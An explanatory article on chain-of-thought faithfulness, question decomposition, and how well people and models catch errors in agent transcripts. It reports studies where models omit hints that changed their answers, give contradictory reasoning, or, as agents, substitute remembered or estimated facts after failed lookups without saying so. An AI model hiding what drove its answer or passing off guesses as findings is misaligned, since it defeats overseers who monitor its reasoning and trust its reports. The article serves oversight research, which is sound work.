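| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

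Answering subquestions in separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning, except in the last row, where the differences may be noise. However, accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. One problem was that the model sometimes generated a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and generated the same subquestion again.

The wrong-suggestion test is the best evidence for isolation. Both kinds of decomposition used subquestions, but only the kind that answered them in separate contexts reduced the effect of the suggestion. Some of the effect remained, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and gave the final answer still had the suggestion in their prompts.

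Inserting mistakes into the reasoning gives weaker evidence. Decomposition in one context showed most of the same difference from chain of thought, so the difference came mainly from the question-and-answer format. The test also counts a model as ignoring its reasoning when it keeps its answer because it noticed and corrected the mistake. This second problem matters more for current models, because *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are mostly robust to such edits.

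Reppert and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee. If the earlier reasoning is the only thing the final call gets that it could use to solve the task, then that reasoning must have contributed to the answer. The 2023 test didn't meet this condition, because the final call had the whole question and could answer from memory.

### Faithfulness in newer models

Luo and colleagues retested separate contexts with three open models from 2026. They used 100 questions designed to bring out social biases, such as which of two conference speakers knew her material when one uses a wheelchair. For each detail in a question, they measured how much changing it affected the answer and how often it appeared as a reason in the model's explanation. The table shows the correlation between these two measures, where 1 is a perfect match.

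The paper also tests its own method, in which a second model deletes every detail that isn't given in the explanation as a reason for the answer, and the first model then answers again.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Separate contexts | Uncredited details removed | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

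Separate contexts helped a little with every model, but the differences were within the margin of error. For Qwen3.5-27B, they didn't reduce the number of details that influenced the answer without appearing in the explanation. Removing uncredited details cut that number from 12 to 6. Luo and colleagues point out that the call that chooses the subquestions still gets the full question. A biased model could generate a subquestion about whether the speaker in the wheelchair had trouble preparing, but no such subquestion about the other speaker. The answers to the subquestions would be honest, but the choice of subquestions would still be biased.

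Reasoning models also leave out things that influenced their answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, the rate was 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma 4 12B.

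On ordinary questions, the measured rates of unfaithful reasoning are much lower. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes argued for "yes" both times, or "no" both times. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Sonnet's 0.04% is compatible with its higher hint figure because the hint figure covers only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while the 0.04% covers all the question pairs and counts only one kind of unfaithfulness.

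These rates may not hold for later models. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, partly because stronger models can do more without writing their reasoning down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training specifically for monitorability can make reasoning more informative and more faithful, though it's unclear how well the gains survive further training.

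### Repairing a program by reading its trace

Iterated Decomposition, the method of Reppert and colleagues, uses readable steps to improve a program rather than to check a single answer. A developer writes a simple decomposition, runs it on questions with known answers, and opens the trace of each failure to find the step that went wrong. The developer then improves that step, for example by splitting it further or giving it more context, and repeats. Ought built a viewer for this called ICE, which displays the calls as an expandable tree and shows the exact prompt and output of each.

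The team tried this on three tasks. The first two were to read papers about medical trials and describe the placebo, or list the experiments, the groups in each and how well participants kept to the treatment. The third was to answer questions about language-processing papers from a dataset called QASPER. The starting program picked the most relevant paragraph and had a GPT-3 model answer from it.

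| Task | Part | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Was there one? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| | What was it? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Participants | Experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| | Groups | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| | Keeping to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER | All questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the placebo task, the starting program got 14 trials wrong when asked whether there was a placebo. All 14 had one, and each time the program had failed to pick the paragraph that said so most clearly. The developers added two methods. In the first, the program asked about every paragraph separately. In the second, it listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any had received a placebo. The traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from the first method, which could not have been learned from the accuracy alone.

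The decomposition wasn't always necessary. A simple keyword search scored 94% on whether there was a placebo, though only 10% on describing it.

The developers knew the right answers, so they knew which traces to open. They had also designed most of the steps, so a repaired step helped with every later paper. Someone checking a search agent usually lacks both advantages, and an agent that writes its own subquestions may produce a different tree each time. The best sign that the repairs carry over to new material is QASPER, where the team reused the program from the participants task.

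### What a reviewer has to compare

In a ReAct transcript, a reviewer can compare each claim with the observation it came from. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the oldest hospital in the United States and electric car charging stations near it. Its Wikipedia lookup failed, so it named the wrong hospital from memory and searched for charging stations near that one. The failed lookup comes right before the invented fact, so a careful reader can catch the error. In a tree of subquestions, the lookup might be in a leaf, and the parent would get only the hospital's name.

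Transcripts are long. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists checked 20 research runs in full, with about 155 actions and 286 claims in each. One pass took between 75 minutes and two and a half hours per run. Few users would spend that long checking a transcript. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as mostly spot checks and rules of thumb.

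Each call in a tree is much shorter, and a reviewer can skip branches that don't affect the answer. But the reviewer also has to check the links between calls, and a two-layer tree of 31 questions has 30 of them. Checking a link means confirming that the subquestion matched what the parent call needed and that the parent call used the answer correctly.

If the root generates the subquestion "In what country is Lost Gravity?" instead of one about where it was manufactured, the sub-call's answer, "the Netherlands", is correct and can have a good source. As with the silent hand-off failures in the code study, a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the subquestion with the original question.

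*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents an algorithm that traces unsupported claims and citation mistakes to the responsible agent in a team. The algorithm's results agreed substantially with the judgments of human annotators.

People can also review an agent's work in a different form from the one the agent used. *Atlas* (2026) displays a long agent run as a tree, with the goal at the root and branches for the paths the agent followed, postponed or ruled out. A program can put the calls of a team of agents into a single sequence, but neither display can restore information that a sub-call never received.

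### How many errors people and models find

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

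The second study compared three formats for summarising finished runs. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants saw different questions with each format, so the comparison is rough. Those who missed an error often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

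The third study added the checklist to the full transcript. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

Diagrams worked better in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where 125 people looked for planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Participants found 73.5% of the errors in plain text and 85.6% in an interactive graph of the same steps. These solutions had only four to seven steps. The graph also included the calculations, whereas the flowchart of the web agent's work summarised its steps, which can hide the detail that went wrong.

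Models also have trouble finding errors in long runs. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs from two kinds of research agent and divided each into segments, such as one search or one check. Experts then marked the segments that contained harmful errors. Of the runs that ended with a correct answer, 36.9% had at least one harmful error, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

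Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined 1,000 of the runs with errors and identified the first harmful segment in only 10% to 16% of them. The average run had 12 segments, so a random pick would be right about 8% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 20% and 24% with a method that lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each one and traces which later steps depend on it.

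None of these studies had reviewers check answers from both a ReAct agent and a recursive decomposer to the same questions, so they don't show which is easier to check. They do suggest that early mistakes are hard to find in both. In *TrajAudit* (2026), an automatic checker for coding agents located 54% to 57% of errors made near the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those made in the first fifth. After an early mistake, there is little correct work to compare the later steps with. In a recursive decomposer, the equivalent mistake is dividing the original question into the wrong subquestions.
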